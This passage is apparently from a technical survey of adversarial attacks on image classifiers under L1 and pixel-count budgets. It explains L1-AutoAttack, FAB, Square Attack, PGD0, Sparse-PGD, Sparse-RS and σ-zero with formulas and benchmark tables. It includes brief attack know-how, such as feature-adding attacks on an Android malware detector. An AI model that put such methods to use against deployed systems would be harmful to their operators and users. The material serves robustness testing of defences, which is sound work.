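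Targeted DLR = −(f_y − f_t) / (f₍₁₎ − ½(f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)).

The denominator has to change because t may be the class with the third-highest score. In that case, the old denominator would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero.

For example, suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 10 and the others 8, 5 and 1, and the target is the class with score 8. The targeted loss is −2/7, and p_y is about 0.88. If all the scores are 100 times larger, the targeted loss is still −2/7, but in single-precision arithmetic p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly 0. The formula needs at least four classes, so someone testing a two-class malware detector would have to replace this member of the ensemble.

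The plain margin also avoids the vanishing probabilities, but it depends on the scale of the scores. In tests on L∞-trained networks, attacks using the margin left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using the logit ratio, and never more than 5 points lower. On L2-trained networks, the choice of loss made little difference.

### FAB

FAB, short for fast adaptive boundary attack, has neither a loss to maximise nor a step size. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced this minimum-norm attack. To approximate the class boundary by a flat surface, it treats the score difference f_t − f_y as linear near the current image and takes the points where the linear function is zero. Ignoring the image box, the L1 distance to this surface is

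|f_t − f_y| / maxᵢ |∂(f_t − f_y)/∂xᵢ|.

Rescaling the scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of this fraction by the same factor. Croce and Hein prove that the whole attack returns the same adversarial example for a rescaled network as for the original.

FAB finds two points on the surface within the box, the one nearest the current image and the one nearest the original. It moves to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly to make crossing the boundary more likely. The weight on the second point keeps the search near the original image. When the prediction changes, FAB saves the image if it is the closest so far, then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues, to look for a smaller change. The original version aims at whichever class boundary seems nearest, while the targeted version in AutoAttack tries nine classes in turn.

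### L1 Square Attack

The three white-box members all depend on gradients. The fourth tries random changes and keeps those that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the method for L2 and L∞ budgets, with changes confined to square regions of the image. In the L1 version, each iteration works as follows:

1. Pick two square windows of equal size at random positions.
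2. Undo all changes in the second window and give the freed budget to the first, along with a share of any budget still unspent. In each colour channel, mix the changes already in the first window with a fixed pattern whose sign is random.
3. Multiply the total change from the original image by 3, and project the result exactly onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the image box.
4. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the current one, and discard it otherwise.

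The windows shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search moves from large regions to small ones.

The original attack, which had no threefold enlargement, placed each candidate on the surface of the ball and clipped it to the box. Croce and Hein found that this works poorly for L1. Suppose the budget is 1 and the proposed change to three colour values is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the first value is only 0.4 from the edge of the box. Clipping gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), which leaves a tenth of the budget unused. The exact projection gives the same result, because the proposed change is already within the L1 limit and only the box has to be enforced. If the attack first enlarges the change to (1.5, 0.9, 0.6), the projection has to reduce it and returns (0.4, 0.45, 0.15), which uses the full budget.

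Enlarging the proposal also makes the change sparser. If all three values had room to move by 1, the original proposal would stay at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but the enlarged one would project to (0.8, 0.2, 0). As in l1-APGD, the projection removes the smallest changes and leaves the large ones with a greater share of the total. Croce and Hein credit this sparsity for the attack's improvement.

Croce and Hein compared L1 Square Attack with two other black-box attacks on twelve CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 12. The Pointwise Attack was designed for L0 budgets, but Tramèr and Boneh and later Maini and colleagues had used it to test L1 robustness. ZO-ADMM is a minimum-norm attack. No code for its L1 version was available, so they adapted the L2 version and tuned it. Square Attack gave the lowest robust accuracy on all twelve networks, 7.9 to 29.6 points below the Pointwise Attack. The earlier L1 tests with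 the Pointwise Attack were therefore much weaker than they could have been. On the L∞-trained network from the previous section's table, accuracy was 69.3% under ZO-ADMM, 57.6% under the Pointwise Attack and 28.0% under Square Attack. ZO-ADMM usually found adversarial examples but could not shrink them to the L1 budget within 5,000 queries.

### What each member adds

The next table shows robust accuracy in percent under each member of the ensemble alone and under the whole ensemble, for 1,000 test images at ε = 12. The first four networks are the ones in the earlier table, and the last is the k-winners-take-all model, whose gradients mislead white-box attacks.

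| Attack | L1-trained | Three norms | L2-trained | L∞-trained | k-winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1 | 84.6 | 91.5 | 88.7 | 79.4 |
| l1-APGD, cross-entropy | 60.8 | 48.9 | 27.9 | 6.1 | 32.2 |
| l1-APGD, targeted DLR | 60.8 | 47.5 | 29.3 | 6.7 | 33.4 |
| Targeted FAB | 65.9 | 59.5 | 32.9 | 13.0 | 78.6 |
| L1 Square Attack | 71.8 | 68.4 | 52.7 | 28.0 | 20.2 |
| Ensemble | 60.3 | 46.8 | 26.9 | 4.9 | 16.9 |

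Cross-entropy was the better loss for l1-APGD on four of the twelve networks and the logit ratio was better on six, with two ties. Using both is worthwhile because together they reduced robust accuracy by up to 5 points more than the better one alone.

FAB and Square Attack added very little on most networks. On six of the twelve, the two l1-APGD attacks alone gave the same robust accuracy as the full ensemble, and on five others the difference was at most 0.3 points, or three images. The exception was the k-winners-take-all model, where the full ensemble broke 103 more images than the l1-APGD attacks did. FAB broke only eight images in total there, so Square Attack accounted for at least 95 of the 103.

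A later study found the same pattern in the L2 and L∞ versions but did not test L1. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched parts of AutoAttack on and off while attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack together changed the success rate by at most 0.2 points, although they took most of the computing time. For one network under an L∞ budget, the first two attacks reached a success rate of 32.2% in 556 seconds, while the full ensemble took 2,449 seconds to reach the same rate. On a fourth network, another k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack raised the success rate by about 10 points.

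Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust networks and saving the full ensemble for suspected gradient masking. That is reasonable for repeated tests of a familiar type of network but risky for a new defense, because the tester may have no reason to suspect masking until a black-box attack succeeds where the white-box attacks failed. A tester short of time could run Square Attack on a random subset of the surviving images, then on all of them if it breaks more than a few. The evidence for keeping FAB is weaker than the evidence for keeping Square Attack.

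### The ensemble against five other attacks

An ensemble whose members share a weakness could still overestimate robustness. To check for this, Croce and Hein compared L1-AutoAttack with a second ensemble of five other attacks: EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, B&B and the Pointwise Attack. They gave SLIDE and B&B ten restarts of 100 iterations each, ALMA 1,000 iterations, and EAD nine searches of 1,000 iterations. L1-AutoAttack used less than half as much total computation as the second ensemble.

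At ε = 12, the ensemble gave a lower robust accuracy than the five rivals combined on seven of the twelve CIFAR-10 networks, the same on one and a higher one on four. The largest reduction was 3.3 points, on the k-winners-take-all model, and its accuracy was never more than 0.7 points higher. At ε = 8, it was lower on nine networks and equal on three. Of two CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet networks, it was lower on two and 0.2 points higher on the other two. Individually, each of the four white-box rivals overestimated robustness by more than 10 points relative to the ensemble on at least one network, even with this larger effort.

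Croce and Hein single out one of the four cases in which the ensemble did worse than the rival attacks. The network, which they had trained with l1-APGD, had a robust accuracy of 60.3% under the ensemble and 59.7% under the rivals. They suggest that it had slightly overfitted to its training attack, meaning that it had become better at resisting the kind of changes l1-APGD finds than other changes of the same size. Two of the ensemble's four attacks are versions of l1-APGD, so the ensemble would tend to miss those other changes too.

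Some of the results fit this explanation. B&B alone reduced this network's accuracy to 59.9%, and this was the only one of the twelve CIFAR-10 networks on which a single competing attack was more effective than the whole ensemble at ε = 12. Overfitting to the training attack can also be far more severe in L1 training. When Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE instead, they saw catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stayed robust to SLIDE while its accuracy under l1-APGD fell to nearly zero.

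But the gap on their own network is only six images out of 1,000, and at ε = 8 both tests gave 70.6%. The ensemble's largest loss, 7.6% against 6.9%, was on a network trained against L∞ changes, where overfitting to l1-APGD cannot be the cause. Overfitting is a plausible explanation for the gap, but ordinary differences between attacks could also explain it. Either way, the L1-trained network's robust accuracy is at most 59.7%. Tests of networks trained with l1-APGD should also include an attack of another type, such as B&B.

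### Capping the change to each colour value

A single L1 figure does not show whether the attacks needed a few drastic changes or could also succeed with many slight ones. The capped attacks in the October 2026 preprint by Shirian and colleagues can separate these cases by keeping the L1 budget fixed while lowering the cap c on the change to each colour value in steps from 64/255 to 2/255.

Their attacks obey the cap at every iteration. In the exact projection from the previous section, this requires only one more limit on the size of each change:

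wᵢ = max{0, min{|vᵢ| − λ, rᵢ, c}}.

If the cap cuts one change short, a smaller λ leaves more of the budget for the others.

They tested 18 settings by running three attacks, l1-APGD, SLIDE and the minimum-norm attack FMN, on six ordinary networks, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The main budgets were ε = 4 on the CIFAR datasets and ε = 20 on ImageNet. For each setting, they looked for the tightest cap under which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate, and in all 18 they found one at or below 32/255. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, the largest single change shrank by a median of 80%, and the effective support nearly tripled.

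The 97% figure is less informative than it looks, because the selection rule already guaranteed 95%. The cap sizes are more informative. The median cap was 8/255, the usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10, and it rose to 32/255 under a stricter requirement of 99%. Ordinary networks therefore do not fail L1 tests mainly because of a few extreme colour values. A filter that removed only large isolated changes would give them little protection against an attacker who knew about it.

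The results were less uniform for adversarially trained networks, on which Shirian and colleagues ran only l1-APGD and SLIDE. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained network, l1-APGD kept 96.6% of its uncapped success rate at a cap of 32/255. That uncapped rate was only 8.7%, because the budget of 4 was a third of the one used in training. Both attacks needed a looser cap of 64/255 on a network that Maini and colleagues trained on three norms. On the two L∞-trained networks, l1-APGD met the 95% requirement only without a cap. SLIDE met it at 4/255 on the ImageNet network, but it succeeded on only 6% of the images there, compared with 21% for uncapped l1-APGD, so its result is weak evidence about the network.

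A tester who wants to impose such a cap must do so during the attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a cap of 16/255, l1-APGD succeeded on about 92% of images when the cap applied throughout. When Shirian and colleagues ran it without a cap and then clipped the finished changes, it succeeded on 47%. FMN succeeded on 92% with the cap applied throughout and 4% with clipping afterward. Clipping removes part of the change without letting the attack compensate by changing other parts of the image. FMN probably suffers more because it looks for the smallest successful change, so removing even a little of it can make the attack fail.

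Capped runs can also strengthen an ordinary L1 test, because their changes still obey the L1 budget. Shirian and colleagues attacked 700 images on an ImageNet network with five runs of l1-APGD without a cap and five with a cap of 64/255. The uncapped runs broke 647 images, and the capped runs broke 661, including 18 that the uncapped runs had missed. Combining both sets raises the success rate from 92.4% to 95.0% but takes twice the computation. The official L1-AutoAttack does not include capped runs. Shirian and colleagues used it as a reference on 1,000 images for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4, where it succeeded on 98.5%, compared with 96.2% for one run of l1-APGD.

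### L1 on public leaderboards

L1 results are harder to compare across papers than L2 or L∞ results. RobustBench, the public ranking that uses AutoAttack, started in 2020 with leaderboards for L∞ changes, L2 changes and common corruptions such as noise and blur. Croce and colleagues' paper describing it lists no L1 leaderboard. In 2025, Melis and colleagues still described AutoAttack as the reference for L∞ and L2 only. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks gradient-based attacks by how close they come to the best known result, so it can help a tester choose an attack but does not rank defenses.

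RobustBench may have added an L1 table since its paper appeared, so a tester should check the site before relying on older lists. If there is no such table, the figures for comparison have to come from individual papers, which may differ in ε, the number of test images and the attacks used. The safest comparison is to download the competing networks, many of which are public, and run L1-AutoAttack on all of them with the same images and budget.

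## Attacks on a limited number of pixels

An attacker with an L0 budget has to choose which pixels to change and which colours to give them. The colours are easier to choose, because each colour value of a chosen pixel can be anything between 0 and 1, so gradient steps followed by clipping work much as they do under an L∞ budget. Choosing the pixels is a discrete problem, so the attacker can't move from one set of pixels to another in small steps.

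The allowed set is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of the L1 ball and the image box. Suppose an image has two mid-grey pixels, (0.5, 0.5), and k = 1. The attacker may change it to (1, 0.5) or (0.5, 1), but not to their midpoint, (0.75, 0.75), which alters both pixels. An attack that has started on the first pixel therefore can't move gradually to the second. It has to undo one change and make the other in a single jump, and the gradient is a poor guide to jumps because it describes only the effect of small changes. Zhong and Liu (2024) add in *Sparse-PGD* that projecting back onto a non-convex set often moves an attack far from the gradient's direction.

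The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues (2016) ranks input features by how strongly the gradients link them to a wrong class, and changes the top ones step by step. The one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a single pixel and colour that change the prediction. Most attacks that testers now use came later.

### PGD0

In 2019, Croce and Hein adapted PGD to pixel budgets by giving it a new projection. Each iteration of the resulting attack, PGD0, starts from the current image x′ and takes a gradient step,

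z = x′ + η ∇L(x′) / ‖∇L(x′)‖₁,

where L is the cross-entropy. Dividing by the L1 size of the gradient makes the total movement equal to the step size η. The step usually alters every pixel, so the attack has to choose k of them to keep. It first clips each colour value zᵢⱼ to the range from 0 to 1, which gives cᵢⱼ. Then it computes a gain for each pixel i,

gainᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² − Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)²,

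keeps the clipped colours of the k pixels with the largest gains, and returns all other pixels to their original colours. The gain is the extra squared distance from z that results from resetting pixel i, so keeping the largest gains gives the nearest allowed image.

The second sum accounts for the image box. Suppose k = 1, the original image has two grey-scale pixels, (0.9, 0.5), and the step leads to (1.6, 1.0). The step moves the first pixel by 0.7 and the second by 0.5, but the box limits the first pixel's change to 0.1. The first pixel's gain is therefore 0.7² − 0.6² = 0.13, while the second's is 0.5² = 0.25, so the attack changes only the second pixel.

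This projection is exact and fast, but the attack tends to get stuck on its early choice of pixels. Suppose it has already turned a black pixel white, and the next step moves that pixel 0.1 beyond the box. The pixel's gain is then 1.1² − 0.1² = 1.2. A black pixel that the attack has not yet changed would have to move by more than 1.1 in the same step to have a larger gain. Otherwise the projection resets it to black, so repeated moves in the same direction do not accumulate. Large steps reduce the problem. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues used a step size equal to half the number of colour values, which moves each value by 0.5 on average before the projection.

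Croce and Hein tested PGD0 on ordinary networks with 20 iterations and ten restarts. On MNIST, it was the strongest attack in their comparison for budgets of four pixels or more. On CIFAR-10, it came close to their much slower black-box attack, CornerSearch. It did less well on robust networks. Croce and colleagues attacked L1-trained and L2-trained networks at k = 24 pixels, where PGD0 reduced robust accuracy to 27.3% and 31.3%, while Sparse-RS reduced it to 19.0% and 14.3%.

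### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-PGD stores a proposed change and a score for every pixel, including the pixels it is not currently changing, so progress on an unselected pixel is not lost. Zhong and Liu write the change as

δᵢⱼ = bᵢ pᵢⱼ.

The value tensor p holds a proposed change for every colour value in the image. The mask b is 1 for the k pixels that the attack changes and 0 for the rest. A gradient step cannot turn a 0 into a 1, so the attack derives the mask from a real-valued score uᵢ for each pixel. Write s for the sigmoid function, s(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and L for the cross-entropy. After a random start, each iteration works as follows:

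1. Compute the gradient Gᵢⱼ = ∂L/∂δᵢⱼ at the current image and, from it, hᵢ = s′(uᵢ) Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ for each pixel.
2. Update the values: pᵢⱼ ← pᵢⱼ + α sign(gᵢⱼ), clipped so that xᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼ stays between 0 and 1. There are two choices for g, described below.
3. Update the scores: u ← u + β h/‖h‖₂.
4. Set bᵢ = 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and bᵢ = 0 for the others.
5. Stop if the network misclassifies the new image. If it does not, and the mask has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, replace all the scores with random ones.

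The sum Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack switched on the stored change to pixel i. The exact derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is usually zero, and so useless, because a small change in a score usually leaves the top k unchanged. Zhong and Liu therefore ignore the selection when they compute the gradient and treat the mask as if it were s(u). The attack skips the score update when h is almost zero, which happens when the scores have reached the flat ends of the sigmoid.

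The two choices for g are:

- The projected gradient, gᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ bᵢ. It is zero outside the mask, so only the k selected pixels get new values.
- The unprojected gradient, gᵢⱼ = Gᵢⱼ s(uᵢ). It updates the values of all pixels.

Since s(uᵢ) is always positive and the attack uses only the sign of g, the unprojected version moves every stored value by α in the direction that raises the loss. This keeps the proposals for unselected pixels up to date, so a pixel that enters the mask later already has a sensible colour. The projected version concentrates on the selected pixels. Zhong and Liu found that the unprojected version explores better and the projected version refines better, and they recommend running both.

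The default step sizes are large. The value step α is 0.25, so a colour value can cross its full range in four iterations. The score step β is a quarter of the square root of the number of pixels, or 8 on CIFAR-10, which changes the scores by a root-mean-square of 0.25 per pixel. The results are not very sensitive to these settings. When Zhong and Liu varied α from 1/16 to 1 on one L1-trained network, robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 19.6%, and it varied by about three points over the same range for β.

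The random restart of the mask matters much more. The mask changes only when a score enters or leaves the top k, so it can stay fixed for a long time while the scores change. On the same network, with k = 20, PGD0 without restarts left a robust accuracy of 49.4%. Splitting the change into values and a mask without the real-valued scores weakened the attack, leaving robust accuracy at 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered it to 33.9%, and adding the random restart lowered it to 18.1%. An older attack called SAIF uses the same split but updates both parts with the Frank-Wolfe method, and Zhong and Liu found that it gets trapped and does poorly on robust networks.

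The next table gives their robust accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at k = 20 pixels, for an ordinary network and one network from each of three kinds of adversarial training. Sparse-PGD ran for 10,000 iterations and Sparse-RS for 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Ordinary | L∞-trained | L2-trained | L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.9 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| PGD0 | 0.4 | 26.9 | 17.2 | 39.8 |
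| Sparse-PGD, projected | 0.0 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 0.0 | 15.1 | 5.8 | 18.8 |
| Sparse-RS | 0.0 | 6.7 | 10.5 | 25.0 |

Both versions of Sparse-PGD were far stronger than PGD0 on the robust networks. Sparse-RS was weaker than Sparse-PGD on the L1-trained and L2-trained networks but stronger on the L∞-trained one. It did even better on networks trained against L0 changes, where gradient masking interferes with white-box attacks. The three best attacks were indistinguishable on the ordinary network, so testers learn little from undefended models about which attack to use on a defense.

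Sparse-PGD also makes faster progress than Sparse-RS when both run for fewer than about 1,000 iterations. Zhong and Liu use 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD to generate examples for adversarial training, where Sparse-RS is too weak to be useful.

### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS uses no gradients, only the network's scores. Like Square Attack, it proposes random changes and keeps those that help. It begins with k random pixels, each in a random extreme colour. An extreme colour has each of its red, green and blue values at either 0 or 1, which gives eight possibilities. Each iteration then makes a swap:

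1. Pick some of the changed pixels at random, and an equal number of unchanged ones.
2. Return the first group to their original colours and give each pixel in the second group a random extreme colour.
3. Query the network. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the current one, and discard it otherwise.

Every candidate changes k pixels to extreme colours, so the attack always uses its full budget and needs no projection. The allowed set is not convex, but this causes no difficulty because the attack moves from one allowed image to another without passing through the images in between.

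For example, take a grey-scale image with five pixels, x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), and a model whose margin is

m(x) = 1 + x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + 0.5x₅.

The original margin is 1.8. With k = 2, suppose the attack starts by turning pixels 1 and 4 white. This gives (1, 0.2, 0.8, 1, 0.6), with a margin of 1.7. The next iteration happens to drop pixel 1, pick pixel 2 and draw white as its random colour. The candidate is (0.5, 1, 0.8, 1, 0.6), with a margin of 1 + 0.5 − 2 + 0.8 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.4. The attack keeps the swap and stops because the model now misclassifies the image. If the iteration had instead dropped pixel 4 and turned pixel 3 white, the margin would have risen to 2.5, and the attack would have discarded the candidate.

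The example also shows a weakness of Sparse-RS, which is that it can accept a wrong colour. If the random colour for pixel 2 had been black, the margin would have been 1.6. The attack would have accepted the change because 1.6 is below 1.7, although black is the wrong colour for pixel 2 and the improvement would have come entirely from undoing the change to pixel 1. Sparse-RS draws colours only for pixels that enter the set, so it would have had to drop pixel 2 and pick it again later to turn it white.

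The number of pixels per swap shrinks during the attack, for the same reason that gradient attacks reduce their step size. The swap size is α·k, rounded to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of one. Here α is a starting constant divided by a number that grows on a fixed schedule. The table shows the schedule for 10,000 queries and the unrounded swap sizes for k = 50 with a starting constant of 0.3, which Croce and colleagues used for untargeted attacks on ImageNet. For other query limits, the attack scales the schedule proportionally.

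| From query | 0 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Swap size | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

When Croce and colleagues kept the swap size constant, small swaps still succeeded often but took more queries, and large swaps succeeded less often. The starting constant is the only setting a tester has to choose, and almost any value worked on an ordinary ImageNet network. On robust CIFAR-10 networks, Zhong and Liu got better results than with the original settings by raising this constant to 0.8 and replacing the margin loss with the cross-entropy loss. At k = 20, their version starts by replacing eight pixels at a time and still replaces two at query 2,000, while the original starts with three and is down to one by query 200. The two papers' "Sparse-RS"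 results therefore come from somewhat different attacks.

Croce and colleagues also analysed why random swaps can succeed with so many pixels to choose from. They took a linear model with d yes-or-no features, in which flipping a feature changes the margin by a fixed amount. An attacker who knew these amounts would flip the k most damaging features. Sparse-RS does not know them, but it can often succeed with features that are merely good, so the relevant quantity is the time it needs to find k features that all belong to the n most damaging. If i of its current features already belong to that group, a swap of one feature adds another with probability

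((k − i)/k) · ((n − i)/(d − k)),

which is the chance of dropping a feature from outside the group times the chance of picking one from inside it. The expected wait is one divided by this probability. For an attack that starts with no feature from the group, the waits add up to

k(d − k) Σ 1/((k − i)(n − i)), summed over i from 0 to k − 1.

With 1,024 features and k = 20, the formula gives about 390 queries if the 20 can be any of the 200 most damaging features. Measuring each feature separately would take about 1,024 queries, and finding exactly the 20 most damaging ones by random swaps would take about 32,000. Random search is therefore efficient when many sets of pixels would fool the model and slow when only a few would. Neural networks are not linear, so the formula is only a rough guide to their behaviour.

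The yes-or-no features in this analysis resemble those of a malware detector. Croce and colleagues attacked a detector trained on part of a collection of about 129,000 Android apps. They only added features, to avoid breaking the apps. Every new value is therefore 1, so Sparse-RS only has to search for which features to add. With budgets of 80 and 160 features, it needed fewer queries than black-box versions of PGD0 and the saliency-map attack.

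CornerSearch, the black-box attack that Croce and Hein published with PGD0, first tries all eight extreme colours on each pixel separately. It then combines changes at random, favouring those that did the most damage on their own. The first stage takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on an ImageNet image. GreedyPixel, a black-box attack from 2025, uses a substitute model to rank the pixels, then tests changes to one pixel at a time and keeps those that lower the loss.

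### Sparse-RS against white-box attacks on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues compared black-box and white-box attacks on two ordinary networks, a VGG and a ResNet, using 500 ImageNet images and k = 50. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per image, except CornerSearch, which had 600,000 and ran on only 100 images. The robust accuracies below are percentages converted from the paper's error rates. The paper's success rates imply that the networks classified about 76% and 78% of the images correctly before the attacks.

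| Unit | Attack | Type | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | Saliency map | white-box | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| 50 pixels | PGD0 | white-box | 13.0 | 18.8 |
| 50 pixels | CornerSearch | black-box | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| 50 pixels | Sparse-RS | black-box | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 50 colour values | EAD | white-box | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50 colour values | SparseFool | white-box | 56.4 | 58.0 |
| 50 colour values | FMN | white-box | 16.2 | 22.4 |
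| 50 colour values | PDPGD | white-box | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| 50 colour values | CornerSearch | black-box | 24.0 | 38.0 |
| 50 colour values | Sparse-RS | black-box | 7.2 | 11.2 |

Sparse-RS was the strongest attack, by a wide margin when the limit was on pixels and a narrow one when it was on colour values. For colour values, it treats the image as a grey-scale one with three times as many pixels. It was allowed 10,000 queries, while the main white-box attacks ran for 1,000 to 2,000 iterations, each of which takes more computation than a query because it also needs a gradient. The higher query limit probably explains little of the result, since in repeated runs at 50 pixels the successful attacks took an average of about 500 queries on the VGG and 690 on the ResNet.

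The results for the saliency-map attack also suggest that a lack of gradient information was not the limiting factor. Croce and colleagues ran a black-box version that estimated the gradient from queries, and it reduced the VGG's robust accuracy to 50.4%, compared with 57.4% for the white-box version, which used exact gradients. The white-box version builds up a single set of pixels and stops when the budget runs out, while the black-box version tests a new set of 50 pixels after every ten queries and so has many chances to find one that works.

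One half of the table limits the number of changed pixels and the other limits the number of changed colour values, so figures from the two halves are not directly comparable. Croce and colleagues could test PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that minimises a substitute for the L0 norm, only in colour values, because the software library they used lacked its pixel version. The figures still show that PDPGD would beat PGD0, another white-box attack, at 50 pixels on the VGG. Changing 50 colour values alters at most 50 pixels, so each of PDPGD's successes would also count under the pixel budget, and it would leave at most 10.4%, compared with 13.0% under PGD0. Sparse-RS's 1.8% in pixels, however, does not show how many images would fall to changes of 50 colour values, because its successful changes may alter up to 150. Comparing that 1.8% with PDPGD's 10.4% would exaggerate the advantage of random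 search. When both attacks are limited to 50 colour values, the figures are 7.2% for Sparse-RS and 10.4% for PDPGD.

PDPGD outperformed Sparse-RS in targeted attacks with k = 150 colour values, succeeding on 92.8% of the images on the VGG and 94.2% on the ResNet, compared with 90.8% and 80.0% for Sparse-RS with 100,000 queries. When the limit was on pixels instead, Sparse-RS had the highest success rate, at 98.2% and 95.6%, compared with 62.8% and 67.8% for PGD0. The study predates Sparse-PGD and σ-zero. Its results support including a black-box attack in every L0 test, but not relying on one alone.

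### σ-zero

The attacks above keep the exact pixel count and look for ways to search within it. σ-zero, a white-box minimum-norm attack, replaces the count with a smooth function that gradient descent can minimise. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, use

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

summed over all d colour values, with σ = 0.001. A change of exactly zero contributes 0, and a large change contributes almost 1. For instance, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. A smaller σ would follow the true count more closely, but the function would then be nearly as hard to optimise as the count itself.

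σ-zero minimises the sum

max{m(x + δ), 0} + 1[correct] + ℓ̂₀(δ)/d,

where m is the margin and 1[correct] equals 1 while the network still classifies the image correctly and 0 afterwards. The first two terms add up to at least 1 for a correctly classified image and to 0 for an adversarial example. The last term is always below 1. Every adversarial example therefore scores better than every image that is still correctly classified, and among adversarial examples the sparser ones score better. This spares the attack the repeated searches for a good penalty weight that EAD needs. The term 1[correct] serves only this argument, as Cinà and colleagues set its gradient to zero and it never affects a step.

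While the network still classifies the image correctly, the gradient comes mostly from the margin, and the attack changes more colour values. Once the image is adversarial, the margin term becomes zero and only ℓ̂₀ remains, so the attack removes changes until the image is correctly classified again. The derivative of ℓ̂₀ with respect to one change is 2δσ/(δ² + σ)², which peaks at a change of about 0.018, where it is about 1,300 times as large as at a change of 0.5. The attack therefore erases small changes and leaves large ones almost untouched, which suits an L0 budget because it limits the number of changes, not their size.

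Gradient descent rarely brings a change to exactly zero, however, and a leftover change of 0.0001 counts as much towards the true L0 size as a change of 1. σ-zero therefore resets to zero every change smaller than a threshold τ, which it adjusts as it goes. With η for the step size, each iteration works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute component, so that the fastest-moving colour value moves by η.
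2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the result to the image box.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than τ.
4. Reduce η along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first and last and faster in between.
5. If the image is now adversarial, raise τ by 0.01η. Otherwise, lower τ by 0.01η.
6. If the image is adversarial and has fewer changed values than the best one so far, save it.

The threshold rises as long as the network still misclassifies the image after changes are removed. When a removal makes the network classify the image correctly again, the threshold falls, so the attack keeps smaller changes that help it cross the boundary again. The adjustments are proportional to η, so they become finer towards the end of the run.

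Cinà and colleagues tested σ-zero against nine attacks for L0 and L1 budgets, in almost 400 comparisons on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. They report that σ-zero had higher success rates, found smaller changes and scaled better to large inputs than the other attacks, without tuning for each model. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks were trained against L1 changes, but none of the networks they list was trained against L0 changes. The comparisons mostly concern the smallest change an attack can find. In the later fixed-budget tests described in the first section, σ-zero was much weaker than Sparse-RS on robust CIFAR-10 networks at 20 pixels, but stronger on four of five ImageNet networks at 50 pixels.

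### Minimum-norm attacks at a fixed budget

A minimum-norm attack's success rate at a budget of k pixels is the share of images on which it finds an adversarial change of at most k pixels. An attack that always finds some adversarial change can do badly by this measure. Croce and Hein ran SparseFool, a white-box attack that minimises the L1 norm as a substitute for L0, on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. It succeeded on every image that the network had classified correctly, but it needed a median of 101 pixels, so its success rate at a budget of 100 pixels was only 49.4%. CornerSearch succeeded on fewer images overall (93.3%), but it needed a median of only 50 pixels, and its success rate at the budget of 100 was 64.0%.

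A fixed-budget attack is not automatically better, since PGD0 reached only 39.3% in the same test. But a minimum-norm attack uses some of its iterations on changes that don't affect robust accuracy at a fixed budget. If k = 20 and the attack has found an adversarial change of 15 pixels, it may use its remaining iterations to reduce that to 8, which does not alter the robust accuracy. On a harder image, the same attack may stop at 23 pixels, and the tester then counts the image as robust. A fixed-budget attack would have used all its iterations to lower the margin within 20 pixels.

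Some attacks also need settings that suit the budget. SAPF, another white-box attack in the ImageNet comparison, changed at least 30,000 colour values on average in its original paper. With a budget of 50 it broke hardly any images, which reflects the mismatch more than the networks' robustness. Croce and colleagues tuned several of the minimum-norm attacks in their comparison, including FMN and EAD, to avoid underrating them in this way.

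Cutting an oversized change down to k pixels works poorly. Zhong and Liu did this with SparseFool, keeping only as much of each finished change as the budget allowed. At 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, SparseFool left the ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 17.5% and the L1-trained network with 65.4%, while the projected version of Sparse-PGD left them with 0.0% and 17.9%. They observe that SparseFool and GreedyFool, a related attack, lose most of their strength when cut this way. A finished minimum-norm change is barely large enough to fool the network, so cutting it can make it fail, as FMN's results showed when Shirian and colleagues clipped its L1 changes afterwards.

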